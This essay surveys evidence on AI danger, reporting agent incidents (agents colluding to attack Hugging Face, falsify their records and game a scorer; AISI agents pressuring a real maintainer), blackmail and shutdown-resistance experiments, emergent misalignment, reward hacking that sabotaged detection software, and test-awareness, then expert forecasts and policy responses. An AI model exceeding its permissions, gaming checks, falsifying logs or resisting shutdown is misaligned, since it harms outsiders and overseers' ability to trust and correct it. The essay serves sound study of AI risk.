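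Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users, and they caution against inferring a motive from actions alone. A model might misjudge which rules matter or repeat habits from training. When the researchers repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. Giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck worked equally well.

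### Incidents that reached real people

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness, but roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

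About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They had reduced safeguards, and most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

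The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They were less interested in finding correct solutions, since many had concluded that their tasks had none. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scorer, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

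LeCun's claim that the agents did what people had asked does not fit the evidence. OpenAI clearly instructed each agent to use only the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so the wish to pass a test does not fully explain their behaviour. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have treated each other's requests as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. They had six days, could not run the main model themselves, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They warn that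 its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

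Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, mostly in one connected series by a single agent, so the actions are not independent pieces of evidence. It is fairer to count the runs in which each model misbehaved, which were 9 of 43 (21 per cent) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI concludes that the agents acted to solve the exercise. It had given them open internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agents believe they could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. This resembles the blocked procedures in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, but it is only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

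The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term is much like Wiener's comparison with the monkey's paw. It fits AISI's agents better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI had told its agents which methods to use and they knowingly broke that rule.

### Models that express ill will

None of these cases requires hostility, though AI systems may still be capable of it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. None of the examples discussed people's place in the world, but the model afterwards sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to users with everyday problems. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight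 questions the researchers had selected, while the original model gave none.

Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

Researchers at OpenAI later found evidence for this explanation. They identified a pattern of activity in the model that was strongest when it was processing the words of morally bad characters. The model gave more malicious answers when they strengthened the pattern and fewer when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the model.

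A system is hostile only if harming people is one of its final goals, so saying vicious things is not enough to make it hostile. A model that answers most questions normally and others viciously may be imitating a villain without pursuing a villain's aims. But the result weakens the argument that machines must lack malice because they did not evolve, since training can accidentally bring out malice that a model learned from human writing.

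*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) shows that the accident can happen without examples of bad advice. Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training, and it then misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained. When asked to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12 per cent of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misconduct, although the model still cheated. As with the insecure code, what the model learned depended on whether the behaviour seemed wrong in context.

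### Recognising a test and playing a part

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, just as a driver who slows down for a speed camera may drive fast elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

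In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It classified the situation as a test in 64.8 per cent of 500 runs and as real in 21.4 per cent. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 per cent of the runs it classified as tests and 55.1 per cent of those it classified as real.

Suppose a model with these two rates recognised 90 per cent of its tests. Testers would observe blackmail in

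0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1 ≈ 11.4

per cent of runs. If the model then met the same situation in real use and took it to be real, the rate would be nearly five times as high. A good result is therefore only as reassuring as the test is convincing.

This calculation takes the model's statements at face value, but Anthropic warns that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its decision. The model might also have called the situation real in runs where it was already inclined to act on it. In the *Instrumental Choices* experiment, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs where a model clearly said that it might be in a test, and it followed the official procedure in 10 of them. They could not count the runs where a model recognised the test but didn't say so.

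Role-play can create the opposite problem by making a harmless model look dangerous. An actor who threatens another actor on stage has not shown that he is violent. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often included the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind found this in 89 per cent of the runs in which the model had been told to allow shutdown but did not comply at once. If the puzzle was to get round the shutdown, resisting it was an attempt to do what the user wanted.

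The blackmail results fit the role-play explanation less well. If Claude Opus 4 had been playing along with a story, it would probably have blackmailed Kyle more often when it said the scenario was a test, but it did so much less often. A defender of that explanation could answer that calling the situation real may have been part of the role.

The possibility that a system is only role-playing is also little reassurance once it has real tools. AISI cannot yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But the person who maintained the software project was real, and the code would have been just as malicious if the agent had thought it was in a game. A system that wrongly believes everything is a test might be more dangerous, because it would not expect its actions to hurt anyone.

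Making a test more or less dramatic cannot remove both problems. A dramatic test invites role-play and is easy to recognise, while a dull one may give the model no incentive to misbehave. The most useful results come from comparing two versions of a test that differ in one respect, since role-play or suspicion would often affect both alike. The effect of blocking the official procedure is therefore stronger evidence about motive than the 96 per cent blackmail rate, though the number is much smaller.

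### From small cases to more capable systems

The experiments and incidents show that an AI system can knowingly break rules and act against people when this helps with an assigned job, but not how often a superior system would do so or how far it would go. Thorstad points out that the models in Palisade's experiment could not have caused significant harm by resisting shutdown. A model that will interfere with a maths test might still stop if it predicted that people would die. The server-room scenario suggests that some models in 2025 would not have stopped, but it is too contrived to be conclusive.

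It is also unclear whether the behaviour gets worse as systems become more capable. In Palisade's experiment, the three most capable models resisted the most. But Migliarini and colleagues found high and low self-preservation rates among both strong and weak models, and two of the strongest models in the *Instrumental Choices* experiment never took a shortcut. Differences in how companies train their models seem to matter at least as much as ability.

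A more capable AI system could try harmful shortcuts less often and still do harm more often. Suppose a weak system gets stuck on 20 per cent of its tasks, tries a harmful shortcut on a fifth of those, and succeeds in one attempt out of ten. It does harm in 0.4 per cent of tasks. A stronger system gets stuck on only 5 per cent and tries a shortcut on the same fraction of those, but succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. It makes a quarter as many attempts but does harm in 0.9 per cent of tasks. These numbers are invented, but AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent might have got its code approved.

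The agents in these incidents also had a much smaller goal than lasting power. Activity in the Hugging Face attack fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped trick the scorer. An agent with a years-long job would have more time and more reason to continue, but nobody has yet observed one doing so.

One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. That is a personal judgement, but the agents' attempts to falsify their own records give some reason to take it seriously. The agents' methods became more sophisticated within days. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests of falsifying records, but could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications. If fewer such incidents are reported in future, training may have improved,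 or agents may have become better at hiding what they do. To tell which, investigators will need records that the agents cannot change.

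## How experts, laboratories and governments judge the two claims

Nobody can yet test a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything, so anyone preparing for one has to rely partly on expert judgement. That judgement has changed a great deal in ten years. In 2016 a panel for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project, wrote in its report on AI and life in 2030 that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

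Russell replied sharply to the sentence in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument or evidence for the claim in the report, and asked what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected that the panel was defending its field against what it saw as an attack.

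Russell was right that a claim about what is possible needs an argument, though his guess about the panel's motive adds little, and the panel did qualify its claim with "probably".

### Forecasts of machines that surpass people

Few researchers now seem to think human-level AI is impossible. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only four of them (3.9 per cent) thought nobody could build AGI, which the survey defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Another 22.3 per cent thought it already existed. Just over half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so nearly all of those who doubted present methods still thought AGI was possible. The sample is small, though, and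 matching a well-trained person is easier than surpassing the best people.

AI Impacts, a research group, published a much larger survey in September 2026. Grace, who listed the gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe, leads the series. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group collected the new answers in December 2024. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents estimated a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2061 in the first survey and 2047 in the third.

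When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast date was 2098, compared with 2042 for tasks. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, 2042 is too unreliable to plan around, though neither date suggests a permanent limit on what AI can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

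The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, with a median year of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives, very roughly, a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The other 20 per cent includes the chance of wars, bans, high prices or a panel that cannot agree, so only part of it supports the ceiling claim.

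The panel's forecasts may be too cautious. When the survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

People who expect machines to surpass humans can still be optimistic about the result. In the Cybernews survey, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad. Yet 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible.

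AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

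Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. According to the article, some questions also required respondents to assume that machines could outperform people at every task. That assumption is reasonable if the aim is to ask how dangerous such machines would be, separately from when they might arrive. But people who dislike the questions may not answer them, and only about a tenth of those invited in 2024 responded.

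Suppose the people who didn't answer were only half as likely as the others to put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The share of everyone invited who would do so is then

0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 25.5 ≈ 28

per cent. That is much less than 51, but still more than a quarter of the field.

People can also take a risk seriously without thinking about it often. In the same survey, 46 per cent thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 83 per cent said this about false information such as deepfakes. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

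The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. In May and June 2026 the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The rapid-progress figure is therefore close to a forecast of the danger if the ceiling claim is false, although it includes misuse as well as machines that act on their own goals.

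Some people inside the laboratories expect a worse outcome, or an earlier one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 per cent but gives no date. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

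Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls absurdly high. He gave this estimate in an interview series by Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees, many of them from safety teams, through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

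NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report, written by more than 270 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, that gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. Other estimates also give 10 per cent, but for very different events.

| Who says about 10 per cent | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, median researcher | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date |
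| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10 per cent of people | 2100 |
| Experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | Ten years |

These estimates can't all be right. Anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance of everybody dying within ten years should see a much higher chance of at least a million deaths in that time. Many people may use "10 per cent" to mean that something is unlikely but still far too likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating such a probability. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got an answer of 10 per cent. The models learned from human writing about AI, so their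 answer is hardly independent of human estimates.

### Why experts disagree

None of these forecasts directly addresses whether a superior machine without hostility would be safe. Severin Field came closer in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Yet 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some accepted a version of the thesis without being familiar with the term.

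Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of the experts, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 per cent agreed that people could always turn them off if they behaved badly. Among those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29 per cent agreed that future systems would be tools, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

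Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the causation may run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The link is also weak. Knowing the term had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short passage about AI. One passage can't teach much, but some sceptics, such as LeCun, already know the argument well.

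Experts also disagree about timing. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, although 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements. Russell argues that a distant risk can still require work now. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, he says, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

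### The main positions

Two people may both put the risk near zero for incompatible reasons. The table sorts the best-known positions by how they judge the two claims.

| Position | Could machines surpass people? | Would such machines be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | No | There will be none |
| LeCun | Yes | Yes, with the right guardrails |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | In some tasks, with gradual effects | Yes, if people govern them well |
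| Bengio | Yes, perhaps within a few years | Nobody knows, so take precautions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No, if built by present methods |

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. That would give people time to develop audits, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues make the persuasion prediction look less secure, but don't refute it, since giving away part of a £1 bonus is at most a mild case of acting against one's own interests.

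This reassurance is stronger than LeCun's because it requires no assumption about a machine's motives, but it depends on adoption staying slow. Adoption inside the laboratories has been fast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. AI companies are unusually keen users of AI, and a hospital or a court may take much longer to adopt it.

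Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to International Business Times's summary of the book, they argue that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that the goals set in training will not last once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a neural network that they have grown rather than designed. The title is true only if a superior machine would almost certainly have catastrophic goals and people would almost certainly fail to stop it.

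Bengio's position requires much less. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that it was "not acceptable" to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control. A person can agree with that while thinking catastrophe is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues also emphasise how little anyone knows about the pace of AI progress. In a pilot study they cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of progress would take only two, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Governments would need very different plans depending on whether that happened.

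Landgrebe and Smith can't both be right with LeCun about what machines can do, so the two positions don't confirm each other. But doubts of different kinds can still add up. Someone who gives the ceiling claim a 10 per cent chance, and thinks a superior machine would have a 50 per cent chance of being safe, should put the chance of avoiding this danger at

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

### The burden of proof

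People who make a claim should support it. Landgrebe and Smith have to show why machines will "never" rule the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to show why "everyone" would die if anyone built superintelligent AI. Russell complains that sceptics have not explained why such AI would "necessarily remain under human control". That standard is too strict, because nobody can show even that an airliner will necessarily land safely.

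Releasing an AI system may endanger people who never agreed to the risk. In many industries, the burden of proof falls on whoever creates the danger. A drug company, for example, has to show that its new drug is safe enough. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use.

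In a safety case for an AI agent, a company could use Bengio and colleagues' three factors to argue that the agent lacks the capability, propensity or opportunity to do serious harm. Finding no hostile intent would address only part of propensity, since the coffee robot could do harm without any hostile intent. The company would also need evidence about what the agent does when harm is the quickest way to finish a job.

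A safety case depends heavily on the model's stated use. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. If the model runs on a computer with no network connection, and a doctor checks every summary, the hospital can argue mainly that the model has little opportunity to cause harm, whatever its goals. The hospital also needs evidence that these barriers work, because the agents in the July 2026 break-in were supposed to be isolated too. If it later lets the same model send emails and order drugs, it needs a new safety case.

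Testing alone can rarely supply enough evidence that an agent is safe. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent does serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, testers would need to run about three million realistic tasks without a failure. Adding safeguards helps, because two that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail only once in a million if their failures are independent. The failures may not be independent with a capable agent, because it may be able to use what it gained by breaking through one safeguard to get through the next.

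#### Whether the burden would block useful technology

Critics of AI safety warnings say the warnings put the benefits of AI at risk. Russell quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), as saying that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replies that nobody calls nuclear safety engineers "against electricity", and that if people fail to deal with the risks, there will be no benefits. The Chernobyl accident did great damage to the nuclear industry. Russell says that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the accident.

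The nuclear example also supports the critics. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, even counting nuclear accidents, so some of the caution after Chernobyl probably led to more deaths. A fair test has to count the harm that delay can do.

Suppose that delaying a medical AI system by a year would lead to 100,000 deaths. Suppose also that a year of safety work would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, by 0.1 percentage points. The work would save 800,000 lives on average, so the delay would be worthwhile. If it reduced the chance by only 0.01 points, it would save 80,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay would take. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for delay depends on how much waiting would reduce the chance of a disaster, as well as on how many people the disaster would kill.

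The objection is strongest against a demand for proof, which no technology could meet. A safety case requires only enough evidence for a particular use, which would be very little for a model that suggests recipes. A more practical problem is that the company selling a system usually writes the system's safety case, and has a strong incentive to find its own argument convincing.

### Responses by laboratories and governments

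In 2023 many leading researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The executives' companies continued to build more capable systems.

Pressure increased in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports his warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were recklessly racing to build systems they could not fully control. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

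On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Altman agreed. Amodei also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. This would ease the problem of companies judging their own products, as long as the outsiders have enough access and can publish their findings.

Irving thinks the call did not go far enough. SMARTmania reports that he thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. A company that stopped would end the risk from its own new models, but the effect on total risk would depend on how much of its work, staff and money moved to less careful rivals.

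Companies also set thresholds for themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This threshold is about how much AI speeds up research, so a system could cross it without any sign of hostility. The announcement is also some evidence of how Anthropic judges the ceiling claim, although a system can greatly speed up research while people still make the important decisions.

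Governments have begun to act on particular models. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. An export control limits who can use a model, so it addresses misuse more than the danger from a model with harmful goals of its own. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought governments would see less need to intervene if companies withheld models voluntarily.

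Researchers disagree about whether AI development should slow down. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one, and 29 per cent the current one. They agreed far more about safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it. They answered in December 2024, a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face.
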